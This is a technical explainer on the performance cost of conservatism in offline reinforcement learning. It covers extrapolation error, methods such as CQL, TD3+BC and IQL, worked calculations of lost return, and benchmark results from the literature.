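# The performance cost of conservatism in offline reinforcement learning

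## What is conservatism in offline reinforcement learning, and what counts as its cost?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the program observes a *state* (its situation), takes an *action*, receives a numerical *reward* and arrives in a new state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state either one action or a probability for each action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run. It usually includes a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by a little over a third. The program's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

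Most reinforcement learning is online, meaning the program tries actions, observes the results and adjusts. In *offline reinforcement learning*, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a fixed dataset of logged states, actions, rewards and next states, and has no contact with the environment until training is over. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses medicine as one example to motivate the setting. The states are symptoms and test results, the actions are tests and treatments, and the data are records of what physicians did. No clinic would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients, so the learner has only these records to learn from.

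The policy that produced the dataset is the *behavior policy*. It is often a mixture (several physicians, or successive versions of a robot's controller), and usually nobody has an explicit description of it. The simplest use of such data is *behavior cloning*, which trains a network by supervised learning to predict the logged action from the state and ignores the rewards. Fujimoto and Gu (2021) point out in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the result depends heavily on who produced the data, so a policy cloned from a novice performs like a novice. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) recommends cloning as a baseline for every offline problem. This is sensible because an offline method that cannot outperform cloning has gained nothing from the rewards.

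To improve on the behavior policy, the learner has to estimate the results of actions that are not in the data. It usually does this with a *Q-function*, or critic, which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. With an accurate Q-function, the policy only has to pick the action with the highest value, so the hard part is learning an accurate one.

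### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on fixed data

Q-learning, the classic way to train a critic, works through the logged transitions one by one. For a transition from state s through action a to state s′, with reward r, it moves Q(s, a) toward the target

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The target contains the critic's own estimate for the next state, a practice called *bootstrapping*. The maximum runs over every action available in s′, including *out-of-distribution* actions, which the dataset rarely or never contains in that state. The network extrapolates the values of those actions, so some will be too low and some too high, and the maximum selects the high ones.

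Suppose a state offers three actions, each truly worth 10. The data contain two of them, which the critic values correctly. The third is untried, and the critic overestimates it at 25. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the target for the preceding step is 1 + 0.9 × 25 = 23.5, when it should be 10. The value of an action that is in the data is now 13.5 too high, and the next round of updates carries nine tenths of that error one step further back. The policy, which follows the highest value, also switches to the untried action.

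An online learner corrects this mistake by taking the overrated action, collecting 10 and lowering its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, observe that overestimates can even help an online learner, because they lead it to explore unfamiliar parts of the environment. A learner with a fixed dataset never gets the experience that would correct the estimate. They named the problem *extrapolation error*: unrealistic value estimates for state-action pairs that the data do not cover. They attribute it to missing data near the action, to too few samples to represent a random environment faithfully, and to a training loss that weights each pair by its frequency in the dataset, when the new policy may encounter quite different pairs.

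Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one, two agents with the same algorithm learned at the same time from the same stream of experience, but only one of them chose the actions that generated it. The other agent did far worse in every trial. In another experiment, the agent learned from a trained expert's data. It soon abandoned the expert's actions for ones whose values it overestimated, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. In some of Kumar and Singh's runs in *Offline reinforcement learning* (2021), the critic predicted a return of around 10 billion while the policy's actual return was negative. More data of the same kind does not always fix the problem. Levine and colleagues reproduce learning curves in which the return rises and then collapses as training continues, even with larger datasets.

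### Three families of conservative methods

*Conservatism*, called pessimism in the more theoretical papers, is the standard remedy. A conservative method is biased against actions that the dataset does not support, even when their estimated values are high. Methods differ in where they apply this bias.

A *value penalty* builds conservatism into the critic. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known example, conservative Q-learning (CQL). CQL adds a term to the critic's training objective that pushes down the values of actions the policy is inclined to take and pushes up those of logged actions. With a strong enough penalty, the critic's estimate of the policy's value is a lower bound on the true value, so a policy can no longer look good because the critic overestimated it. The policy can still choose actions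 outside the data when the lowered values favor them. A related approach subtracts a measure of uncertainty from each estimate. Che (2025) explains in *A Tutorial* that, in small problems, this amount is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of times the state-action pair occurs in the data. Such counts aren't available in large problems, where practitioners often use the lower of two critics' estimates instead.

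A *policy constraint* keeps the learned policy close to the data. Fujimoto and Gu's TD3+BC takes the online algorithm TD3 and adds a behavior-cloning term to the policy's objective, so the policy is trained to choose high-value actions but is penalized for departing from the logged ones. The only other change is that the states are rescaled. Because the policy stays near the data, the critic's targets rarely involve actions the critic wasn't trained on. But the policy stays there even when the data are poor. Levine and colleagues warn that such constraints may come "at a substantial cost in final performance", since every policy close to the behavior policy may be much worse than the best one the data would allow.

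*In-sample learning* trains the critic without evaluating unseen actions, instead of evaluating them and lowering their estimated values. One example is implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021). For each state, IQL estimates a value from the logged actions alone, using an asymmetric regression that gives better actions more weight. At one setting, the estimate is the average value of the logged actions, and toward the other extreme it approaches the value of the best action within the data's support. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, concludes from IQL that a method can improve on its data without maximizing over unsupported actions. IQL is still conservative because it extracts its policy by cloning logged actions, with extra weight on those of high estimated value. When that extra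 weight is small, the result is close to ordinary cloning.

Each family has at least one number, the *conservatism coefficient*, that sets how conservative it is. CQL and TD3+BC both call theirs alpha, but a larger alpha makes CQL more conservative and TD3+BC less so. *Over-conservatism* means conservatism beyond the level that gives the best return from the same data with the same method. Researchers are still working to reduce it. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) lists several successors to CQL designed to undo its excessive pessimism, and proposes another.

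### Measuring the loss

Return comes in whatever units the designer of a task chose, so raw figures from different tasks do not compare. Most of the literature uses the *normalized score* that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, attached to their benchmark, a collection of simulated tasks with ready-made datasets:

normalized score = 100 × (return − random) / (expert − random)

"Random" is the average return of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random, and "expert" is the return of a reference agent for the task. For the simulated running robots, the reference agent is trained online, and a policy that outperforms it scores above 100.

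For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Kim and Oh give reference returns of −280.18 for a random policy and 12,135.0 for an expert. The difference is 12,415.18, so one point of score equals about 124 units of return. A policy with a return of 5,555 scores 100 × (5,555 + 280.18) / 12,415.18 = 47.0. Kim and Oh report that score for CQL on data from a partly trained agent, and 43.2 for behavior cloning on the same data.

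Whether 47 is a good result depends on the comparison, and this is where discussions of the "cost" of conservatism often go astray. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and π_α for the policy that a method learns from a given dataset with coefficient α. Three differences are worth keeping apart:

- the *gap to the optimum*, J(π\*) − J(π_α), where π\* is the best policy possible in the environment;
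- the *gap to the data's best*, J(π_D) − J(π_α), where π_D is the best policy the dataset could support;
- the *tuning gap*, J(π_best) − J(π_α), where π_best comes from the same method and the same data with the best coefficient.

Theorists usually start from the gap between a learned policy's performance and the optimum, which Che calls suboptimality. Blaming conservatism for this gap is unfair, because no algorithm can be expected to find the actions that lead to high reward if the data contain no trace of them. According to Che, when the data cover only part of the environment, the aim becomes a policy comparable to one that the data do cover.

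The gap to the data's best measures how far a learned policy falls short of π_D. Under a strict reading, π_D is the best policy among those that use only actions the behavior policy sometimes takes. It can be far better than the behavior policy itself. Fu and colleagues give the example of *stitching*, in which a learner combines one trajectory from A to B with another from B to C to get a route from A to C that is not in the data. Levine and colleagues describe an extreme case, a behavior policy that acts uniformly at random. Every action then occurs in the data, so the data's best is the optimum. But a constraint that keeps the learned policy's action probabilities close to the behavior policy's will force it to act almost at random, and the whole loss comes from that constraint.

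In realistic tasks nobody can compute π_D, but the scores of rival methods on the same dataset give a rough lower bound on its performance. In one D4RL task, a simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze, but most of the logged runs head for other places. On the medium-sized maze with hand-picked destinations, Kim and Oh report 10.6 for TD3+BC, 61.2 for CQL and 71.2 for IQL. The data evidently allowed a score of about 71, and TD3+BC fell some 60 points short of it. Conservatism may not explain the whole gap, since limited samples and imperfect network training also widen it. We also can't tell from three scores whether TD3+BC had a badly chosen coefficient or whether no coefficient would have helped.

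Separating those two explanations requires the tuning gap, which holds the method and the data fixed and varies only the strictness. The gap directly measures over-conservatism if α is too strict, but if α is too lax, it measures the damage from too little conservatism. It also excludes any loss that a method suffers at every setting, so a small tuning gap is compatible with a large gap to the data's best.

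In a hypothetical example, the optimal policy scores 100, the best policy the data can support scores 70, and the method scores 60 with its best conservatism coefficient but 45 with the coefficient actually used. The method falls 55 points short of the optimum, but 30 of those points are due to the dataset, so conservatism can account for at most 25. Of these, 15 come from an overly strict coefficient. The other 10 remain even at the best coefficient, and the kind of conservatism the method uses may or may not be one of the causes.

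### Why users need to know the price

People choose conservative methods for safety in a narrow sense, because these methods guard against actions whose estimated value is high only because of errors in the critic. The remaining actions can still be harmful, and a policy that stays close to careless behavior in the data will be careless too. A hospital or robotics firm that uses a conservative method has to ask how much the policy can still improve on the people or controllers that produced the data, since that improvement was the reason to use reinforcement learning.

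The performance lost to conservatism is also hard for a user to measure. Finding the best coefficient requires running several candidate policies in the environment and comparing their returns, which the offline setting is meant to avoid. Fujimoto and Gu make this point about tuning in general. Fu and colleagues add that tuning in the simulator, as earlier work did, leads to over-optimistic expectations of what a method will achieve without one, so they set aside separate tasks for tuning. Kim and Oh find that CQL's return is very sensitive to its coefficient, so a setting carried over from another problem may greatly reduce return.

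Too much conservatism is harder to detect than too little. If a critic predicts a return of 10 billion, the error is obvious from the training log. An overly conservative policy has modest value estimates and takes actions similar to the logged ones, and the return it failed to earn is not recorded anywhere.

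## How does a conservative penalty turn into lost return?

A conservative method optimizes for both estimated return and closeness to the data, and its coefficient sets their relative weight. The policy loses return when the penalty on a better action exceeds the extra reward, because it then chooses a worse action. In a very small problem, one can calculate the loss by hand.

### The CQL objective

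Kumar and colleagues train the critic to minimize

α · ( E[Q(s, a), a from the policy] − E[Q(s, a), a from the data] ) + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ]

where E stands for an average over the states in the dataset. The last term is the *Bellman error*, the ordinary loss of Q-learning. It measures how far the value of a logged action lies from its bootstrapped target y, which here uses the policy's action in the next state instead of the maximum. It covers logged actions only, so it places no direct restriction on the value of an action that the data lack.

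The first average in the penalty lowers the values of actions that the current policy favors. The main variant replaces this average with a soft maximum over all actions, so it lowers the highest action values the most.

The second average raises the values of logged actions, which keeps the critic from becoming far too pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues checked this on three datasets for Hopper, the one-legged robot. The critic's predictions were 7 to 43 points below the policy's actual discounted return with the full loss, and 23 to 157 points below it without the raising term.

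Low estimates don't cost any return by themselves. If every action in a state lost the same 40 points, the policy would choose exactly as before. But CQL's penalty is uneven. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero for a logged action gives

Q(s, a) = y − α · ( π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1 )

where π(a|s) is the probability that the learned policy takes action a in state s, and π_β(a|s) is the same probability for the behavior policy. An action that the learned policy takes five times as often as the behavior policy did loses 4α. An action that it has abandoned gains α.

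### The same penalty, seen from the policy

Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest value under this critic is also the one that maximizes

A conservative penalty can change the training objective from the return J(π) to J(π) − α / (1 − γ) · E[ D(π, π_β) ], with D = Σ over a of π(a|s) · ( π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1 ). Here π_β is the policy that collected the data, α is the penalty weight, γ is the discount factor, and the expectation is over the states π visits. D is zero when π matches π_β and grows as π favors actions that π_β rarely takes. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective can therefore have a lower return than the policy that maximizes J(π) alone.

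Here J is the return in the environment estimated from the logged transitions, and the average is over the states the learned policy would visit in that environment. The factor 1 / (1 − γ) turns a per-step average into a total for the whole run. Because of the penalty for leaving the behavior policy, CQL acts as a policy constraint, although it changes only the critic's loss. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this form, return on the dataset minus that penalty, to define conservative offline methods in general.

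D is zero when the two policies match. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) contains a short proof that D equals the *chi-square divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) had already equated this divergence with the gap between CQL's values and the true ones when there is no approximation error.

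The divergence has the behavior policy's probability in its denominator, so it is large when a policy favors rare actions. If a policy always takes an action that makes up half the data in a state, D is 1. If the action makes up a tenth of the data, D is 9, and if it makes up a thousandth, D is 999. The penalty depends only on these frequencies, not on how good the action is.

### Two actions with known rewards

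Suppose that a task has one state and lasts one step. One action pays 1.0 and the other pays 1.5. The behavior policy took the poorer action 90% of the time and the better one 10% of the time, so its average return is 1.05. Suppose also that the learner knows both rewards exactly. If p is the probability that the learned policy takes the better action, its return is 1 + 0.5p, and the penalized objective is

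1 + 0.5p − α · ( p² / 0.1 + (1 − p)² / 0.9 − 1 ).

The derivative is zero at p = 0.1 + 0.0225 / α. Where this formula exceeds 1, p stays at 1.

| Coefficient α | Probability of the better action | Return | Share of the possible gain over the behavior policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.275 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 1.1625 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.06 | 2.5% |

With exact rewards there are no overestimated actions to guard against, so over-conservatism causes the whole shortfall from 1.5. An α of up to 0.025 does not reduce the return. Above that, each doubling of α halves the remaining gain over the behavior policy. The learned policy never becomes worse than the behavior policy, but at α = 1 it is barely better.

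The largest penalty coefficient α that causes no loss depends on the data. For two actions it equals bΔ / 2, where b is the share of the better action in the log and Δ is its advantage in reward. If Δ is 0.5 and the behavior policy took the better action half the time, α can be as high as 0.125. If it took that action 1% of the time, the limit is 0.0025. The limit is also proportional to Δ, so a coefficient that suits one task can be far too large for another with the same data but rewards on a smaller scale.

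Zhang and colleagues observed this kind of decline when they trained CQL on mixtures of random and expert data for two simulated robots. Each dataset had a million transitions, and CQL's score fell as the random share rose from 50% to 90%. The expert share also shrank, so the penalty may not account for the whole decline.

### The TD3+BC objective

In TD3+BC the policy outputs a single action π(s) in each state. Fujimoto and Gu train it to maximize the average, over logged pairs of state and action, of

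λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², with λ = α / (average of |Q(s, a)| over the data).

The squared distance to the logged action a is the behavior-cloning term. When actions range from −1 to 1, this distance is at most 4 per action dimension, but the size of Q depends on the units of the reward. Dividing Q by its average absolute value makes the two terms comparable across tasks. Fujimoto and Gu set α to 2.5 by default and compute the average on each mini-batch.

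TD3+BC works with continuous actions, so in this version of the two-action example the poorer action lies at 0 and the better one at 1, with the reward rising linearly between them. The average logged action is 0.1, and the objective is highest at 0.1 + λ / 4. The average value in the data is 1.05, so the default α gives λ of about 2.4. The policy then outputs roughly 0.7 and earns about 1.35. With α = 1 it outputs 0.34 and earns 1.17, and it reaches the better action only when α is about 3.8.

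Dividing by the average |Q| corrects for the units of the reward but not for its baseline. If both rewards rise by 10, the better action is still better by 0.5, but λ drops to about 0.23 and the policy's output to about 0.16, so the method becomes much more conservative.

These calculations assume exact values and exact optimization. In practice, a neural network estimates the values of neighboring actions together, and the policy improves in small steps along the critic's gradient. This creates several other ways for the penalty to reduce return.

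### Sharp drops at the edge of the data

CQL lowers an action's value by α · (π / π_β − 1), which grows without limit as π_β approaches zero. At α = 0.05, if the policy always takes an action that makes up 10% of the data, CQL lowers that action's value by 0.45. If the action makes up only 0.1% of the data, the reduction is about 50. If the action never appears in the data, no Bellman error counteracts the penalty, and the value can keep falling as long as the penalty's samples include that action.

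*Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the result with a diagram in which the value function drops steeply at the boundary of the data's *support*, the set of actions that the behavior policy sometimes takes. The drop obstructs learning because a policy for continuous actions improves by moving in the direction in which Q rises. Near the drop, Q rises steeply toward the data, so the policy moves back toward the data even when better actions lie outside the support.

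Choi and Xu (2026) reproduced the effect in *RankQ*, using a toy problem with one state and a two-dimensional action. Actions inside a central circle succeeded and earned 1, while the logged failures earned 0 and all lay to the right of the circle. They trained several critics on these data, then followed each critic's slope uphill from eight sampled actions. CQL's values and slopes were several orders of magnitude larger than those of the other critics. Many of CQL's paths ended at logged failures even though the data also contained successful actions. The same happened with Cal-QL, a variant of CQL that limits how far values can fall.

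They also tracked the slopes while training a simulated robot arm to stack cubes. CQL produced the largest spikes, although these shrank later in the offline phase. But the spikes don't explain a loss of offline return in this experiment, because CQL's success rate right after offline training was 5.6%, compared with 4.2% for their own method, whose slopes stayed steady throughout. The policy that produced the data had started at 8%. They worry about steep slopes mainly because a policy may become unstable if online training begins near a spike.

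### Blurred differences between good and bad actions

CQL is designed to widen the gap in value between logged actions and overestimated actions outside the data, but it can also narrow the gap between a good rare action and a mediocre common one within the data. In the two-action example at α = 0.05, the value of the better action falls from 1.5 to 1.275 and the value of the worse action rises from 1.0 to 1.025, which halves the gap. Errors of 0.15 in opposite directions can then reverse the order of the two actions, though they would be too small to do so without the penalty.

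The practical version of CQL can erase the difference between the two actions' estimated values. The table above assumes that CQL fully evaluates each candidate policy before comparing it with the others, but the practical version alternates between small updates to the critic and to the policy. The policy then keeps shifting toward the action with the higher estimated value until the two estimates are equal. In the example, this happens at p = 0.1 + 0.045 / α, the earlier curve with its coefficient halved. At α = 0.1, the critic values both actions at 1.05, the average return of the behavior policy, although their true returns are 1.5 and 1.0.

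Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a similar explanation for deep networks. They suggest that an excessive penalty lowers values across the board and compresses their range, so the critic no longer separates good candidate actions from bad ones. They use this to explain why CQL's success rate on a simulated cube-handling task fell once the penalty coefficient was high enough. They recorded success and the share of actions outside the usual range of a cloned policy, but not the spread of the Q-values, so the compression remains a plausible inference.

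Choi and Xu provide more direct evidence by measuring how often a critic valued a successful action above a worse one. CQL did about as well as their method when the worse action was random or heavily distorted. It was less accurate when the worse action was a slightly altered copy of the good one or came from an unrelated state, though it later nearly caught up on the slightly altered copies. Their method trains on exactly these comparisons, so its lead is expected. The result is more useful for showing that CQL is weaker at telling similar or plausible actions apart.

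The term that raises the values of logged actions causes a related problem, because it raises them for failed attempts as well as successful ones. In another experiment, Choi and Xu started from a pretrained robot policy that takes a camera image and a written instruction as input. They collected 200 of its attempts at each task and trained on those. For cube stacking and for placing a spoon in a bowl, about 80% of the attempts had failed.

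| Method, after offline training | Carrot onto plate | Cube stacking | Spoon into bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 73.5% | 24.0% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary actor-critic, no penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CQL | 74.3% | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| Choi and Xu's method | 89.7% | 70.7% | 47.8% |

CQL's penalty prevented the total collapse that the ordinary learner suffered, but on the two failure-heavy tasks CQL ended below the policy that had produced its data. Tuning is unlikely to explain this, since coefficients of 0.2, 1 and 5 made little difference on the carrot task. The data evidently supported a much better policy, so the shortfall is part of the gap between CQL's policy and the best one the data could support. Choi and Xu blame CQL's equal preference for all logged actions, including those from failed attempts. However, when they restricted the penalty to successful attempts on cube stacking,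 performance stayed near the starting level, so the treatment of failures can't be the only cause.

### Blocked stitching

Stitching often depends on an action that was uncommon in the state where two logged trajectories meet. A penalty based on frequency is high for these actions, and the losses compound when a route requires several of them. If a policy takes the correct action 55% of the time, as in the two-action example at α = 0.05, it gets through five such states in a row about 5% of the time.

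In *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a small grid task to isolate this problem. The agent can move only right or down, one zigzag path leads to the goal, and a wrong move ends the run. The behavior policy becomes less likely to choose the correct move as it gets closer to the goal. Gao, Guo and colleagues trained two policy-constraint methods, BRAC and SPOT, on a million logged steps. BRAC's probability of moving correctly declined along the path much as the behavior policy's did. SPOT usually moved correctly where the correct move was common in the data but failed where it was rare.

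The penalties account for both patterns. BRAC's penalty includes the log of the ratio between the learned and logged probabilities, so the learned probabilities are a reweighted version of the logged ones. SPOT's penalty is minus the log of the logged probability of the action the policy takes. In the two-action example, SPOT's penalty is 0.11 for the common action and 2.30 for the better one. With a coefficient above roughly 0.23, the better action's extra penalty exceeds its extra 0.5 of reward, so the policy always takes the common action and earns 1.0, less than the behavior policy's 1.05.

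Kumar and colleagues found the same weakness on D4RL's maze tasks. On the medium and large mazes, BRAC scored 0 throughout, and BEAR, another policy-constraint method, scored 0 on all but one dataset, where it scored 8. CQL scored above 50 on the medium mazes and about 15 on the large ones. CQL is also conservative, so the form of the constraint evidently matters, not only its presence. Another possible cause is that BRAC and BEAR need an estimate of the behavior policy, which is hard to obtain when the data come from several sources.

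Other papers reach the same conclusion about policy constraints. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists stitching together suboptimal behavior as one of their difficulties, and *ASTRO* (2025) argues that effective stitching has to go beyond the constraints of the behavior policy. *BATS* (Char, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to applying a constraint uniformly to the whole dataset. Its method first plans over the logged transitions, adding short links between states, and computes the best policy for the resulting network. In one example, cloning that policy avoided the unwanted behavior that uniform constraints caused, because the policy being copied was already good.

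### Pulled toward the average action

TD3+BC's squared-distance penalty is smallest at the average logged action in each state. If the behavior policy was consistently biased, the penalty pulls the learned policy toward that bias, even when the critic is perfect. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in a problem where the best action is (0, 0) and the 10,000 logged actions cluster around (2, 2). With each of three forms of the penalty, the policy settled between the center of the cluster and the best action. With exact action values and the default α, TD3+BC's formula gives about (1.6, 1.6), a fifth of the way from the center of the cluster to the best action.

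The average action is an especially poor target when the data contain two good but different actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization* (2021) plots a case where all logged actions lie between −0.25 and 0.25 and the best ones are at the two ends. With a strong constraint, BRAC's objective peaks near 0, midway between the two good actions. With a weak constraint, it peaks far outside the range of the data, where no data support the critic's estimates.

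*SelfBC* (2024) attributes TD3+BC's over-conservatism to the same attachment, since TD3+BC's final policy closely resembles the behavior policy. Relaxing the constraint helps at first but makes training less stable and often leads to collapse.

A single coefficient may be too strict in some states of a task and too lax in others. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) describes an agent that passes through a narrow room, where the logged actions barely vary, and a wide one, where they vary a lot. A strong constraint works in the narrow room because the behavior policy's usual action there is good, but in the wide room it holds the policy to a range of mostly mediocre actions. A constraint weak enough for the wide room lets the policy take bad out-of-distribution actions in the narrow one, which can destabilize the policy.

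## What does conservatism protect against, and what happens without it?

On narrow data, a learner with no conservatism usually does much worse than an overly conservative one. Kumar and colleagues built CQL on soft actor-critic (SAC), an online algorithm, and compared the two on D4RL's simulated robots. D4RL's "random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one and "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-replay" data are the experience the medium agent gathered during training, and "medium-expert" data combine data from the medium and expert policies.

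After training on near-perfect expert data, SAC did about as badly as random actions, scoring −1.9 on HalfCheetah, 0.7 on Hopper and −0.3 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. CQL and behavior cloning both scored above 100 on all three. On medium data, SAC's scores ranged from −4.3 to 0.9 and CQL's from 44.4 to 79.2. The two came close only on random data, where SAC was slightly ahead on Hopper (11.3 to 10.8). A random policy tries many different actions, which leaves fewer actions out of distribution.

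This comparison may overstate the penalty's effect. Kumar and colleagues took SAC's scores from the D4RL benchmark paper, and CQL also differs from SAC in other ways, including a deeper network and an initial phase of pure imitation. When Fujimoto and Gu removed such changes from CQL, its scores dropped sharply on many datasets. Their own algorithm, TD3+BC, allows a cleaner test. Without its behavior-cloning term, it performed poorly on everything except some random datasets. The complete algorithm never scored below plain cloning, even on expert data.

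The unprotected learners fail because they greatly overestimate their policies' returns. On medium Hopper data, Kumar and colleagues took the lowest estimate from sets of critics, and it exceeded the policy's true return by about 26 trillion with 2 critics, 438 million with 4, 1.1 trillion with 10 and 885,000 with 20. BEAR, the policy-constraint method, overestimated the return by only 4 on the same data, but by about 1,400 on a more varied Hopper dataset. CQL's estimates stayed below the true return on both.

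### Extra penalties on a conservative method

Those experiments remove most of the conservatism at once. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) tested a smaller change. Its method, LOOP, trains a policy and a critic with an existing offline algorithm, then plans a few steps ahead whenever the policy runs. It proposes sequences of actions, predicts their results with several learned models of the robot, and adds the critic's value for the final state. LOOP scores each plan by the average predicted return minus a coefficient times the standard deviation across the models, which penalizes plans on which the models disagree.

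Sikchi and colleagues ran LOOP on top of two algorithms that are already conservative, CRR and PLAS. They tried coefficients of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 and kept the best for each dataset.

| Dataset | CRR, no penalty | CRR, best coefficient | PLAS, no penalty | PLAS, best coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random | 10.31 | 10.68 | 10.67 | 10.71 |
| HalfCheetah random | 5.12 | 7.55 | 26.14 | same (0) |
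| Walker2d random | 2.04 | same (0) | 2.83 | same (0) |
| Hopper medium | 78.56 | 85.83 | 54.97 | 56.47 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 41.54 | same (0) | 38.01 | 39.54 |
| Walker2d medium | 75.21 | 79.18 | 52.66 | same (0) |
| Hopper medium-replay | 28.28 | 29.08 | 31.08 | 31.29 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 42.71 | 42.84 | 44.01 | 44.25 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 23.17 | 27.30 | 32.99 | 41.16 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 104.57 | 113.71 | 98.87 | 114.32 |
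| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 23.84 | 24.19 | 94.19 | 98.16 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 104.57 | 105.76 | 97.87 | 99.03 |

In 5 of the 24 cases the best coefficient was zero, and in 7 more the penalty added less than one point. Because Sikchi and colleagues chose each coefficient by its score, the tuned version could never do worse than the version without a penalty, and gains this small may be due to chance. The largest gains, between 7 and 15 points, were all on Hopper and Walker2d. Those two robots can fall, which ends the run, so a plan built on a wrong prediction may lower their scores more than it lowers HalfCheetah's.

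Most of the protection came from drawing LOOP's plans from the conservative policy. Sikchi and colleagues also tried a looser version that gave the policy's proposals a weight of 5% instead of 100% and refined each plan five times instead of once. It scored no higher than 16 on any of the nine non-random datasets, where CRR alone had scored between 20 and 112. They attribute the drop to plans that lead to states outside the data, where the critic's values are too high.

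### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Conservatism can also make up for bad reward labels. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) kept the logged states and actions but replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs flipped. They trained about 16,000 agents using CQL, IQL, ATAC, PSPI and the decision transformer. ATAC and PSPI are pessimistic methods with theoretical guarantees. The decision transformer predicts actions from a desired return and has no setting for pessimism.

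Hopper's true reward is a bonus for each step upright plus forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Flipping its sign penalizes standing and running. Yet ATAC policies trained on medium data with flipped rewards stayed upright for an average of 998 out of a possible 1,000 steps, longer than ATAC policies trained on the true reward. On random and medium Hopper data and medium Walker2d data, ATAC and PSPI generally scored well when trained on wrong rewards, and in a few cases they outscored policies trained on the true rewards.

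These results have two caveats. Li and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately for every dataset and reward label, using the true score in the simulator, so the true reward still influenced which policies they reported. When training on wrong rewards, they also deleted the recorded falls from the Hopper and Walker2d data, because a policy could otherwise have stayed within the data by falling. To measure the effect of the deletion, they trained on the true reward with the falls removed as well. The table gives the average number of steps before the robot fell or the episode reached its limit.

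| Data and algorithm | Logged runs | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero reward | Flipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random, ATAC | 22 | 79 | 567 | 714 | 959 |
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 457 | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 998 |
| Hopper medium-replay, ATAC | 197 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 905 | 910 |
| Walker2d medium, ATAC | 840 | 977 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 840 | 991 | 130 | 105 | 322 |

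On random Hopper data, deleting the falls accounts for much of ATAC's improvement. Deleting them also makes CQL's failure harder to explain. CQL did badly with wrong rewards on almost every Walker2d dataset, but with the falls deleted it lasted only 130 steps on medium data even with the true reward, so the wrong rewards can't be the main cause. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes less stable when no logged run has a marked end.

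### Why staying in the data can be enough

Li and colleagues call the effect a *survival instinct*. A pessimistic learner assigns low values outside the data, so it favors policies that stay inside for as long as possible. Suppose that every logged reward is zero, the discount factor is 0.99, and the learner values anything outside the data at −100. A policy that leaves the data after 20 steps is then worth about −82, one that leaves after 500 steps is worth about −0.7, and one that never leaves is worth 0. The learner therefore chooses to stay, although the rewards contain no information. The effect requires enough pessimism. If every logged reward is instead −1, staying forever is worth −100, so the learner stays only if it values the outside at less than −100.

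It also requires data in which staying among the logged states means doing well. A logged Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so a policy can remain among those states for long only by staying upright, and in most of these datasets the longer runs have higher returns. Li and colleagues call this pattern *length bias* and illustrate it with a grid where an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Runs that touched lava stopped early, while an agent at the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic method for small problems found the same successful route with all three wrong rewards. Behavior cloning failed because it copies logged actions without regard to where they eventually lead.

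Their theorem gives two conditions for this. First, the data must contain every state and action that the optimal policy visits, with a bounded ratio between how often the policy visits them and how often they appear in the data. Second, the algorithm must do nearly as well as possible under every reward function that agrees with the labels on the data, whatever values that function takes elsewhere. One such function heavily penalizes leaving the data, so the algorithm in effect maximizes the labeled reward subject to a constraint against leaving. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and several model-based methods have this property when their pessimism is strong enough. Their list does not include CQL or IQL.

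The remaining condition is *positive data bias*. Take every policy that maximizes one of the wrong rewards while staying in the data. If each of them satisfies

J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ ε

where J is the return under the true reward, the data are 1/ε-positively biased, with some allowance for policies that solve the constrained problem only approximately. Under these conditions, the learned policy is close to optimal and rarely leaves the data, and the remaining error shrinks with more pessimism and more data.

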